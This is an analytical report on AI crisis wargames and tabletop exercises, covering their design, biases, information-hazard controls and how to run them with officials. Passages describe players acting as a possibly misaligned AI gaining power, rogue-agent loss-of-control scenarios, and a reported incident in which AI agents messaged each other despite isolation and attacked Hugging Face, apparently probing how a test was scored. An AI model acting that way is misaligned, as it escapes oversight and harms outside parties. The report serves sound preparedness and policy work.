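The game, which Shahar Avin developed at the Cambridge research centre CSER, began in 2017 as free-form role play. Players chose their own roles and could try anything, and the facilitator used his own understanding of the world to decide what happened. Avin and colleagues asked players to be realistic without being too cautious. About one action in ten was meant to be something the player thought had only a 10 per cent chance of happening. The stories varied so much that the designers found it hard to see patterns in them, and in 2019 they added fixed teams and rules. Versions now exist for several audiences, including a board game for teaching. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page, the aim is to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions.

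The teams are usually the US and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. It also has a stock of AI talent, which in later versions stands for data and computing power as well as researchers.

Teams develop technologies by assigning talent to a "technology tree", a chart showing which advances make others possible. One branch covers AI that handles language and models the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. In the players' briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a team that develops a general language model gains a point of talent. It can then build a text-completion product, which adds to its budget, or an automated propaganda system, which adds to its soft power.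 Early success brings more talent for the next round, so a leading team can extend its lead.

The fourth and highest level has two technologies that the designers call radically transformative, meaning they would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. One is AGI, which in the game is a single system that pursues goals. The other is a broad collection of specialised AI services.

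A turn represents two years and takes about half an hour. The teams negotiate, and then each chooses two actions of any kind, at least one of them public, without knowing the others' choices. A team might pass a law, poach researchers, hack a competitor or blockade Taiwan. Each team also assigns its talent, openly or in secret. The facilitator then resolves all the actions together and tells the players how the world has changed. A game of four to six turns covers eight to twelve years.

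The game uses six-sided dice to introduce chance, and a five or a six is a success. In the 2020 version, a team rolled one die for each point of talent it put into a project, so more talent made success much more likely but never certain. If one success is enough, one die gives a 33 per cent chance, two give 56 per cent and four give 80 per cent.

A team wins if it safely develops a transformative technology, or if it holds a three-point lead in one of its powers or its budget for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, falls to zero, or if any team develops a transformative technology without enough safety work. When two teams finish together, each rolls separately for safety, and everyone loses if either roll fails. If each team had a 70 per cent chance of being safe, for example, there would be only a 49 per cent chance that both were.

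The facilitator decides much of what the dice do not, including whether an action is possible and how hard it is. If the American team tries to nationalise a company, he may require a further roll to represent opposition in Congress or a challenge in court. He can announce a scientific breakthrough by someone outside the game. When teams sign a treaty, he may ask each of them in secret whether it will comply, and he makes cheating harder if they have put effort into verification. In a debrief after the last turn, he reveals what the teams did in secret, and players can dispute his rulings. Avin and colleagues regard this discussion as a check on the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

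### What three facilitators reported from 43 games

The 2025 paper draws on 43 games, or almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024. Between them, Avin, James Fox and Gruetzemacher had facilitated all of the games. Their colleague Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any, led a structured elicitation, a procedure for drawing out and combining people's judgements. The facilitators agreed on three questions, about lessons for policymakers, recurring behaviour in the games and changes in their own views. Each reread notes on his own games and listed his answers alone, and then the three worked together to sort the answers into groups. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) called Saeri an independent party in the preprint, but he is also a co-author.

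They found twelve recurring patterns, several of which concern races. When teams did their research in public, the companies almost always raced each other. Players in company roles spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but neglected it until the final turns. Several teams often reached transformative AI together on the last turn. In "quite a few" games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

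The facilitators report that no team ever delayed deploying transformative AI because of an imminent safety concern, even though facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many of the players already knew about AI safety. Some teams did pause earlier, before anyone had reached the highest level, and the facilitators say those games often went better.

Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. In those that did, at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually cheated. The facilitators still believe that good endings almost always required coordination, and that coordination worked best when teams recognised the problem early and built trust over several turns. Rushed agreements near the end often collapsed into cyberattacks or military conflict. Even a treaty that nobody broke did not guarantee a good ending, because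 the team that finished usually still had to roll for safety.

Cybersecurity often decided who won. Teams began by spying on each other's research. Late in a game, if one bloc led in AI and the other in cyber power, a single theft could erase the AI lead. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe theft of a model's trained parameters, or of the methods behind it, as one of the most common events in all the games. It frequently surprised the victims. This pattern may be the most useful one for officials, because a government can help companies guard their models without first reaching an agreement with China.

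Players in government roles tended to respond to harms that had already appeared, and some were still working on misinformation while companies were pursuing transformative AI. Global stability typically fell from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan for its chip factories, but losing the chips usually slowed AI development without stopping it. The American team was often busy with elections, and a change of president could undo its agreements.

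### How much of this comes from the rules

Some of these results follow from how the designers built the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Companies then outran governments. This default outcome can be a good lesson, but it is not independent evidence that real governments will fail in the same way. Nationalisation was harder for the American team partly because facilitators required extra rolls for it. Teams may have broken treaties partly because a facilitator took each one aside and asked whether it wanted to cheat.

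The scoring also encouraged racing, because a team could win by being first to build safe transformative AI. The incentive was even stronger on the last turn, when a team that waited would win nothing and the players would not have to live with the consequences of deploying. These incentives weaken the finding that no team ever delayed deployment. A real chief executive with doubts about a system could wait six months and still have a company, but would also have to think about investors and a share price, which the players did not.

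Other patterns came less from the rules. The players representing the Chinese government and its national company usually sat together and planned as one team without being told to, even though the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. The American government's players had to spend the early turns persuading companies to work with them. The difference shows how the players imagined the two countries. They may have been right, but most of them came from Europe and North America, and the facilitators noticed that such players were less comfortable in Chinese roles. Even Americans struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

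The list of clients is a more serious limit. It includes AI companies, insurers, think tanks, student groups and university courses, and all five conference games took place at effective altruism events, where concern about AI risk is common. None of the 43 games has a government as its client, though three are labelled "other", and a few officials may have played in the rest. The facilitators observed that players in government roles struggled to invent effective policies, and concluded that governments need outside experts early. But these players were mostly students and people who work on AI. Officials with experience of passing laws might have done better, or might have spent even longer on the problems they already faced.

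A sceptic could also argue that the facilitators found what they expected to find. All three work on the risks of advanced AI, and one of the game's two stated purposes is to raise awareness of those risks. They designed the rules, ruled on the players' actions, recalled the games and wrote the paper. A facilitator who expects a treaty to fail may set a harder dice roll for its success and remember the treaties that failed better than those that held. Clients also paid for about half the games, although the facilitators' fee was fixed regardless of what happened in play.

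Gruetzemacher and colleagues raise most of these points themselves. They reply that they used a structured procedure, with separate lists and written notes, and that readers should keep the remaining bias in mind. They call on other teams to develop and run their own games so that people can compare the results. They also say a separate study will use surveys and interviews to measure the effect on players.

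This reply answers part of the objection. Separate lists stop one facilitator from agreeing with another on the day. They do less to correct for beliefs that all three share, and the paper concedes that the men had been exchanging lessons for years, so their reflections are not independent. Written notes help against poor memory, but the facilitators had filled in the form for only 17 of the 43 games. The paper describes most of the patterns with words such as "often" and "usually" instead of counts. A more convincing test would have a sceptic facilitate under the same rules, while someone with no stake in the result counted the treaties and thefts.

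The facilitators' change of mind shows why this matters. They report that they have become much more worried about a military conflict over AI, and somewhat more willing to accept China "winning" the race if a treaty protects the independence of Western states. They had seen that players representing the Chinese government tended to take safety seriously. But those players were mostly Westerners, many with an interest in AI safety, so the facilitators may have learned how people like themselves would govern China rather than something about China itself.

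The designers can better defend their assumption about the speed of AI progress. They made technology advance faster in the game than they thought likely, partly for drama and partly so that the political world would still be recognisable at the end. Avin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they pointed this out in every debrief, whereas the players in Dark Winter heard no such warning about how fast smallpox spread. By 2024 the facilitators thought that the game's pace had turned out closer to the truth than their own forecasts, though this does not vindicate the rest of the rules.

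The objection also matters less when the purpose is training. A minister whose team loses its lead to a theft on the last turn learns why security must come early, no matter how often such thefts would happen in reality. The objection matters most when someone cites the games as evidence of what states and companies will do.

### The AI Futures Project's game

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses a rival-team game with a much shorter time frame. The group is known mainly for *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 story of how companies might build AI far more capable than people within a few years, with two endings, one more hopeful than the other. About 25 tabletop exercises informed the story, and the game starts partway through it. Because the two share assumptions, a game that ends much as the story does is only weak support for either.

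Play begins at April 2027 in the story, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any person. China is close behind and has stolen the system's trained parameters, so it can run a copy. Players take the roles of the American and Chinese governments, the leading AI companies, Europe and the people working on AI safety. Each half-hour round covers a few months. As in Intelligence Rising, the facilitator has to rule quickly on whatever the players think of.

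The main difference is that someone plays the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes taking this role, which began with a roll of the dice and became more powerful each round. In at least one version, the player draws the AI's goals at random, and these may match what its makers intended, conflict with it or do some of both. The other players have to work out how far the AI is an ally or an adversary. Intelligence Rising decides whether an advanced system is safe mainly by a dice roll at the end, so its players learn less about what an unsafe system might do before then.

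This also creates a difficulty that games about people don't have. Adler points out that he is not a superintelligence and that a real one would have better plans than his. The facilitator can compensate only by letting the AI's plans work better than a person's would, but nobody knows how much better they should work. After seeing AI systems gain power through persuasion in a game, one player doubted that real ones would be as persuasive.

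On the AI 2027 website, the organisers report more than 30 runs of the game, with players including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. They say the game has helped their own thinking and that of many participants. They do not say how many congressional staff took part or what any of those staff did afterwards. Adler says in his title that he changed his mind, but he had already worked professionally on AI safety.

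The organisers have not published an equivalent of the 43-game study, so the reported outcomes come from individual players. One player compared two variants. In the first, an unusually capable and worried American government led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In the second, China had the worried and capable government while the other players behaved as people would expect, and the AI systems won easily. The player thought China had too little computing power and influence to bring others into a deal. In the first game, even partners such as Brazil refused to support a Chinese counterproposal for fear of opposing the United States. The second game also started only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. One of the organisers thought a bolder Chinese team might have succeeded.

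Two games cannot show that an American-led pause would work and a Chinese-led one would fail. The games differed in their players and dice rolls as well as in which government was worried, and the organisers had decided in advance how willing Washington was to negotiate. In the second game, Taiwan became more important after missiles destroyed many of the world's data centres, a development few people would have scripted. The island's monthly chip production was now much larger relative to the computing power that remained.

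Other organisations can adapt the format. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* describes a version about the future of farmed animals and the movement to protect them. The organisers first ran the original game unchanged to learn how it worked, then wrote their own scenario, tried it at one event and revised it for another. Their final version took four rounds and three hours. Anyone adapting such a game for a ministry could sensibly follow the same steps, because a trial with volunteers can expose confusing rules before a minister plays.

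### Who should play

Serving officials can act immediately on what they learn, whereas former officials have to persuade someone else to act. Dark Winter's players, most of them former officials, had to rely on testimony and a video to persuade others. An organiser who wants influence should therefore try hard to recruit serving officials.

Serving officials tend to be less candid than retired ones. If a serving defence minister says in an exercise that she would bomb a foreign data centre, any journalist in the room could report it and her colleagues might worry. She may recite existing policy instead, whereas a retired minister can admit that the policy makes no sense. The organisers can reduce the risk by forbidding players to reveal who said what, as they did in at least one run of the AI Futures Project's game. They can also give serving officials someone else's job. A finance minister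 who plays the head of an AI company can explain why she would not tell the government about a theft without anyone mistaking this for her ministry's view. But she will learn less about her own powers, so swapping jobs suits a rival-team game better than a test of a plan.

Ministers would make the decisions in a crisis, but they rarely have five hours to spare and may lose their posts at the next election. Their staff usually have more time, draft the options that ministers choose from and may still be there for the next government. Staff can tell the organisers which form has to go to which office, but they cannot promise money. If both attend, the staff may wait to hear what the minister thinks. For an exercise meant to persuade, a short discussion with ministers is probably worth more than a long game with their deputies. An exercise that tests an existing plan, like those of the US cybersecurity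 agency, needs the people who would carry it out.

Technical knowledge improves decisions in some roles more than in others. Avin and colleagues found that most players had some idea of what an American president wants and can do, but few had a similar understanding of a technology company's chief executive or the head of an AI laboratory. If generalists play those roles, officials may prepare for a company that behaves unlike any in the industry. People from AI companies would play them better, though they may also use the exercise to argue their employer's case. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players with a technical background concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business thought about institutions and markets. A team with both kinds of players is less likely to overlook either set of issues.

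In a discussion exercise, it may be wiser to make the technical experts advisers rather than players. Officials in a real crisis will have to make decisions with an incomplete grasp of the technology, and an exercise can hide that weakness if an AI researcher quietly takes over the decision. An adviser can still correct a plan that rests on a mistake, such as an order to delete a model that thousands of people have already copied.

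Organisers can only choose among people who will accept the invitation. Intelligence Rising found most of its groups by word of mouth, which led mainly to people who already cared about AI risk. In 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to bring the game to Washington, especially to members of the Trump administration. Sentient Futures selected players for their potential influence on the animal movement and matched roles to their expertise, but it was inviting people from a movement it already knew.

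Organizers can also reach officials by hosting the exercise jointly with a government office. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, reports on a full-day exercise that CIGI hosted in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The participants came from government, universities and business. Officials can more easily spend a day on an exercise that their own government is hosting, but the government office may want a say in the scenario in return.

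If the aim is to persuade, the most valuable players are officials who doubt the threat and have the power to address it. They are also the least likely to come, and the most likely to object when a facilitator's ruling seems to favour disaster. They can challenge the scenario in a discussion exercise, while a rival-team game lets them try to prove it wrong by playing well. This is some reason to offer sceptics a rival-team game, if its rules allow them to succeed.

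## Writing the scenario and limiting its technical detail

Few government decisions depend on how the attackers succeeded, although a sceptical official will ask. The writer of a scenario can therefore start from the decisions and work back to the facts players need to make them.

### A scale of detail

An organiser can sort these facts into four steps, from the least hazardous to the most. The first is the consequences, such as how many people are ill, which hospitals have lost their records and how long the power will be out. The second is the kind of capability involved, such as whether an AI system acted without human direction and whether other people can get the same system. The third is the points where someone could intervene, for instance by refusing a suspicious order or shutting down a data centre. The fourth is the method of attack, which covers the materials, procedures and software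 flaws that the attackers used and includes most of the operational detail.

Ministers can make many decisions in a crisis knowing only its consequences. They can decide whether to warn the public, open emergency stocks or move patients once they know who is affected and how quickly the damage is spreading.

Officials need to know about the capability when they choose whom to confront and whom to ask for help. In RAND's exercise on a large cyberattack, Smith and colleagues found that players favoured an assertive response to forestall a move on Taiwan if China was to blame, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if a rogue AI system was responsible. The players thought doing both would be very hard. They could debate their response without knowing which flaw the attackers had exploited.

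Officials deciding on rules and budgets need to know where they can intervene. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a two-day workshop at which 22 experts worked in small teams on the chain from an AI model to biological harm. The teams looked for ways to reduce the risk from model capabilities, weak points in supply chains and gaps in regulation. Such work does not need a story about one particular attack, but it still carries some risk, because a list of possible checks also shows an attacker which ones do not exist yet. It is usually enough to tell ministers that suppliers could check their customers, without naming the suppliers that don't.

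The people who repair the damage need to know the method of attack. Engineers closing a hole in hospital software must know exactly where it is, and a company that screens orders must know what to look for. An exercise for them may have to include the method, with few players and tight control over the documents. Ministers sometimes come close to asking for the method too. RAND's players wanted to know whether more attacks would follow, and Smith and colleagues concluded that the government would need to identify the targeted weakness quickly. That work falls to the government's analysts, and a facilitator can tell ministers how many other systems share the weakness, how long repairs will take and whether the attackers could strike again without describing the weakness itself.

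### The Munich exercise of February 2025

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, ran an exercise on AI and biology at the 2025 Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of politicians, officials and security experts. It was the fifth exercise the two organisations had held together. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) describes a discussion exercise with 14 players, including a Harvard professor of government, the director of the German army's microbiology institute and two people from a company that makes synthetic DNA.

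The first turn was set on 15 July 2026, when an outbreak in the fictional country of Ankovia had reached 13 countries, with 54,712 cases and 821 deaths. Doctors had no effective vaccine or treatment, and scientists saw signs that somebody had engineered the virus. By the second turn, four weeks later, there were 363,333 cases and 9,715 deaths. Investigators had traced the attack to KILL-9, a fictional extremist group with trained scientists among its members, and had confirmed that it used AI tools made for designing biological systems. The third turn was set a year later, on 14 August 2027. A vaccine was finally being distributed, but there had been 856,763,136 cases and 60,206,021 deaths.

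The players then became an international commission of inquiry and judged six ways to prevent the misuse of such tools. They preferred managed access, under which developers check who users are before giving them access to the most powerful tools. They also supported incentives, such as making research grants depend on safety rules. Most saw value in tools that screen their own output, though one player said existing screens "aren't very good". The players doubted that codes of conduct would stop a determined attacker and disagreed sharply about punishment. Most wanted to reject controls on training data or explore them only in very limited contexts, because so much biological data is already public.

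To compare these measures, the players needed to know what kind of tools KILL-9 had used and where somebody might have stopped the group, but not what the group had done to the virus. The published report nevertheless covers all four steps of the scale.

| Step | What the NTI report discloses | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Cases, deaths, countries affected, ventilator shortages, arrival of a vaccine | All players |
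| Kind of capability | A well-funded group with trained scientists used AI design tools | All players |
| Points of intervention | Access to the tools, screening of their output, orders for synthetic DNA, purchases of equipment, suspicious payments | Players choosing rules and budgets |
| Method | The type of virus, the changes to it, what each tool contributed, how the group got its supplies, a second plan that it never carried out | Specialists checking whether the scenario is feasible |

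The items under "method" do not amount to instructions, and a specialist would probably learn little from them. Still, Severance and colleagues could have left them out without weakening their recommendations, which concern research on safeguards, government AI institutes, an international platform and the use of AI for defence. NTI's web summary, *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* by O'Prey and Teran, opens with the deaths, the extremist group and its use of AI. That is nearly all a general reader needs, but the summary too names the type of virus.

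NTI had a reason to include more technical detail. Several players were specialists, and part of the discussion was about whether such an attack was technically feasible, which nobody could judge from a death toll.

### Keeping the method out of circulation

Before the exercise, an organiser can ask a few specialists who are not players to read a full version of the scenario, judge whether the attack could work and remove any details the players do not need. When a minister asks how the attackers did it, the facilitator can then explain who checked the method, what they concluded and where they disagreed. The answer will be more convincing if the ministry's own scientific adviser was one of the reviewers.

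Reviewers checking for hazards have to ask what an attacker could take from the text, whereas ordinary peer review mainly checks quality. They should therefore include somebody who knows how attackers work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a report of a laboratory trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, offers a good precedent. An advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the results before authorising publication. For a tabletop exercise, such a board should read the briefings, injects, videos and after-action report together, since facts that are harmless separately may be hazardous in combination.

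Using an invented country also helps organisers avoid a quarrel with a real one, which was useful in Munich, where two of the players came from Chinese organisations. Using an invented product keeps attackers from learning which real hospital system or laboratory supplier the writer considers the weakest. But describing a real attack method is just as dangerous when the scenario is set in a fictional country such as Ankovia. If officials want to find out who may sign an order, the scenario needs their own laws and ministries, so the home country should be real, even if the attacker and the stolen AI model are invented.

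Organisers will often need separate versions for players and the public. The players' version can list the points of intervention, while the public version describes the consequences, the kind of capability and the recommendations. If players ask for something sensitive, as RAND's players did when they asked for a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, organisers can publish the request and put the answer in a restricted annex.

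Each version needs a marking that shows how widely readers may share it. Cybersecurity teams often use the Traffic Light Protocol, in which red restricts a document to its recipients, amber to their organisations and green to their wider professional community, while "clear" allows publication.

Exercise material also needs a label marking it as fiction. On 9 November 1979, American air-defence aircraft took off in response to a missile attack that did not exist, because a recorded exercise scenario had mistakenly gone out beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recounts that built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. The article also describes a hypothetical modern version in which one AI assistant summarises an invented strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing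 and a third proposes a response. The officer in charge then has three consistent documents and no sign that they all come from one exercise. A label on the cover would not prevent this, so the material needs one on every page, throughout every video and in the files themselves.

### Demonstrated, extrapolated or invented

The writer can mark each important assumption in a scenario as demonstrated, extrapolated or invented, because labeling the whole scenario as fiction doesn't tell players which assumptions are true. An assumption is demonstrated if it has already happened and the evidence is open to inspection. It is extrapolated if the writer has extended a known trend, and invented if the story needed it. In the scenario of the stolen AI model, the ability of AI systems to break into computer networks is demonstrated. The assumption that one could disable the hospitals of two regions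 within days is extrapolated, and the theft on Friday night is invented.

The NTI report does something similar for its epidemic. An appendix lists each value in the model with either a source or the word "Scenario". The transmission rate of 2.4 new infections per case comes from natural outbreaks of a related virus, so it has a firmer basis than the rate of 10 in Dark Winter. The report lowers its rate by 40 per cent from day 30, based on evidence from COVID-19. It marks the share of patients who fall severely ill and the date of the vaccine as "Scenario".

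This openness lets readers catch mistakes. The appendix gives a global vaccination rate of 4 million doses a day and describes this as close to the peak during COVID-19. At that rate, giving everyone in the world one dose would take more than five years, whereas the real campaign reached most people within two. The error hardly affects the death toll, because the story ends soon after vaccination begins, but readers could not have noticed it if the writers had published only their totals. Those totals would be better rounded, because no health authority could count exactly 856,763,136 cases, and the false precision makes an invented number look measured.

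The appendix covers only the epidemic. Officials most need a label on the claim that AI made the attack possible, but Severance and colleagues rely on the players to judge that claim.

### What "plausible" does not tell an official

The first finding of the Munich exercise is that the fictional pandemic was a "plausible, high-consequence bioterror scenario" and worth acting soon to prevent. But several players said it was typical of events that are assumed to be unlikely but that security professionals still find realistic. The players broadly agreed that only technically sophisticated groups could make such a virus at present, and some pointed out that attackers would still need equipment, materials and practical laboratory skill.

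The Euronews article *Extremists could use AI to make bioweapons capable of sparking future pandemics* (Galvin, 2025) reported that the experts considered the scenario "entirely plausible in the coming years", but it did not mention that some of them had assumed a low probability.

A year after the exercise, Hong and colleagues published the most direct test so far of one part of the argument, that AI gives untrained people the skills to make a virus. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without teachers in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. The materials were low-risk, and the tasks did not form one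 procedure. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three. Such a small difference could easily be due to chance.

AI may still have helped. The group with AI did better at four of the five tasks, and a later analysis of the pooled data suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, calls it a "snapshot" of mid-2025 in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* By contrast, Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were about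 four times as accurate as those without it on biology problems solved at a computer. The AI models seem to have helped much more with answering questions than with laboratory work.

A scenario can lead players to overestimate the chance that an attack would succeed, even when they are right to find each step believable, because every step has to work. In the AI group studied by Hong and colleagues, 69, 16 and 18 per cent of participants succeeded at the three core tasks individually, but only 5 per cent succeeded at all three. The attack in a scenario usually has many more steps.

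The trial does not refute the Munich finding, because KILL-9 had trained virologists and plenty of money. It does count against the players' suggestion that AI might soon let much less skilled people do the same, though only for the models of that summer. Developers have since given stronger warnings. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), a document on how it tested the model, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, not a trial, but it concerns attackers more like KILL-9 than like Boston undergraduates. A scenario written today should cite both the trial and the system card, and mark any help AI gives novices in the laboratory as extrapolated.

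Experts' confidence is a poor substitute for such evidence. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast the results before they came out. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the group with AI would complete the core sequence, about five times the actual figure. The virologists, who knew the work best, predicted 40 per cent. The superforecasters came closest, with 16 per cent. The groups were small, so the size of the gaps between them is uncertain, but the paper's analysis suggests that the order of the groups is robust.

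The same people also estimated the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least a trillion dollars of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a two-hundredfold difference. People at either end of that range could call the Munich scenario plausible and want to prevent it.

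The agreement of fourteen players is therefore almost no evidence of how probable the scenario is. Organisers who want a probability should ask the players for estimates. Each player can privately write down the probability of a defined event in a given year, before and after the discussion. If the estimates move closer together, the players may have learned from the evidence or just from each other, so the organisers should report the first set as well.

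### Using real incidents

Scenarios in which AI systems act on their own have become easier to support with evidence. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of the agents had exchanged messages although they were supposedly isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

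The order in which people found out may be the most useful part of the incident for a scenario writer. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its technical report on the incident (August 2026). A writer could set the first turn in the four days between 16 and 20 July, when the council knows that somebody has attacked an important company but the firm whose system did it has not yet realised. RAND's researchers had to invent a delay of this kind for the cyberattack scenario they wrote in 2025. A writer can now use a real one without describing how the agents got in.

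Basing a scenario on real events also makes it easier to see which parts are invented. The incident shows that AI agents can coordinate and attack an organisation outside their test, but not that they could spread through the world's power and water systems, as in RAND's scenario. METR thought that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, so a writer who gives them a desire for power should label that motive as invented.

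Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, mentions an attack by a person, in which a hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of customers of South Korean banks. There is no comparable case in biology, so scenarios about engineered pandemics will depend on extrapolation for longer than scenarios about hacking.

Using real incidents has drawbacks. Officials may prepare for a repeat of the last one, and a discussion about a real company can turn into an argument over blame, especially if its staff are in the room. The writer can avoid the argument by inventing a company and mentioning the real incident in a note. Published investigations may also describe the method used, so it is best to take from them only the dates, the scale, and who knew what when.

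### Conclusions written in advance

A scenario can be accurate in every detail and still leave players only one conclusion to reach. In Munich, the commission of inquiry's task was to prevent the misuse of AI tools, and all six measures on the players' list dealt with AI. Yet the NTI model implies that a shortage of ventilators was the immediate cause of most of the deaths. If every patient who sought treatment had received a ventilator, the model's assumptions would give about 12 million deaths instead of 60 million. That would have taken far more ventilators than the world has, but a real commission would surely have asked about hospitals, stockpiles and earlier vaccines too. An official could learn which safeguards on AI tools the players preferred, but not whether those safeguards would save more lives than the same money spent on hospitals.

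RAND's cyberattack exercise has a milder form of the problem. Smith and colleagues report that attribution, working out who was responsible, emerged as a key need. It was bound to come up, because the researchers withheld the culprit's identity in the first turn and asked players how to respond to the uncertainty. In the second turn, players learned that rogue AI agents were to blame, since the team "chose to lean into" the risk of losing control of AI. The finding that players' preferred responses were incompatible is more informative, because nothing in the script required it. RAND later ran 26 more games, each set in a future where advances in AGI outpace governance, according to the summary of RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*. Players in such a future will naturally ask for more preparation, so the request is weak evidence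 that governments are unprepared. Their specific requests are better evidence of what is missing.

Severance and colleagues write that their exercise would not have been possible without Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk and biosecurity. RAND paid for the cyberattack exercise with income from its operations and gifts made or recommended by supporters, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, Jaan Tallinn, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments and Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse. Several of these supporters are known for their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. RAND states that "RAND donors and grantors have no influence over research findings or recommendations."

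This may well be true, but the main worry remains. A donor who fears a loss of control over AI can support a centre that already studies the subject, without interfering with its findings, and more exercises then start from that fear. RAND also says that it initiated the research independently, but donors may still affect which research a centre can afford to continue.

On the other hand, writers can build a conclusion into a scenario without any influence from donors. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games that RAND funded from its own resources, including unrestricted gifts. In the scenario, China exploits Americans' anger about AI and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The writers decided in advance that China was responsible and left the players to debate how to respond.

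Hosts and partners have interests as well. Severance and colleagues make clear that the recommendations in the Munich report are the organisers' own, and one of them calls for more support for a forum that NTI set up. The players had wanted an international forum but showed little interest in entirely new regimes. A year earlier, also in Munich, FP Analytics (2024) had produced a simulation on AI and pandemics with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations. The coalition helps to lead an international effort to develop vaccines within 100 days of a new threat, and a story about a fast-moving pandemic is likely to make that effort look necessary. It may be necessary, but officials should know that one of the organisers was already committed to it.

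AI companies now have their own reasons to take part. According to an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan, executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms are privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They also hope to educate members of Congress and influence the laws that might follow such an event. OpenAI told Axios that it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable. A company that uses such a scenario to brief legislators has an obvious interest in which remedies the scenario includes.

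Industry funding can create the opposite suspicion. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the laboratory trial and had a representative on the board that authorised publication. It would presumably welcome the finding that AI gives novices little help. But Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure of success before the trial started, so nobody could choose a more convenient one afterwards. The organisers of an exercise can take a similar precaution by writing down, before play begins, what they expect the players to conclude and what would count against it, then publishing both with the results. They can also ask someone who disagrees with them to read the scenario and name a sensible answer that it rules out. In Munich, such a critic might have added a seventh measure to the commission's list, to spend the money on hospitals and vaccines.

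## Running an AI crisis exercise with officials

RAND calls its procedure for leading participants through an AI crisis scenario "Day After AGI", after its nuclear exercises of the 1990s. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND now puts the total in the hundreds. The procedure is simple enough for any ministry to copy, but the results take more care to interpret, because they depend on who attended and what the organisers showed them.

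### RAND's procedure

The exercise takes two hours, needs 10 to 16 players, and requires no preparation from them. Smith and colleagues explain that they kept these demands low so that they could repeat the exercise with many kinds of people, since nobody yet knows whose experience will matter most in an AI crisis. Some groups play the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level body that advises the American president on national security, with the facilitator as National Security Advisor. Each player represents a department's interests but does not have to imitate its actual head. Other groups take no roles and draw on experience from their own jobs.

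The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Anything it does not mention stays as it is today, including national politics, relations with other countries and the weak points in computer systems. This leaves much less to explain, and a treasury official, for example, can rely on what she knows about her own powers. However, players may have to accept a leap in AI within a year or so while little else has changed.

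In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis and answers their questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the government should try to achieve, which of the staff's proposed options would help, and what consequences each might have. The players try to agree on a recommendation to the president. In the second turn, the expert briefs them again, usually with worse news, though sometimes the crisis has only developed in a way they did not expect. At the end, the facilitator asks them to judge their first decisions given what they now know.

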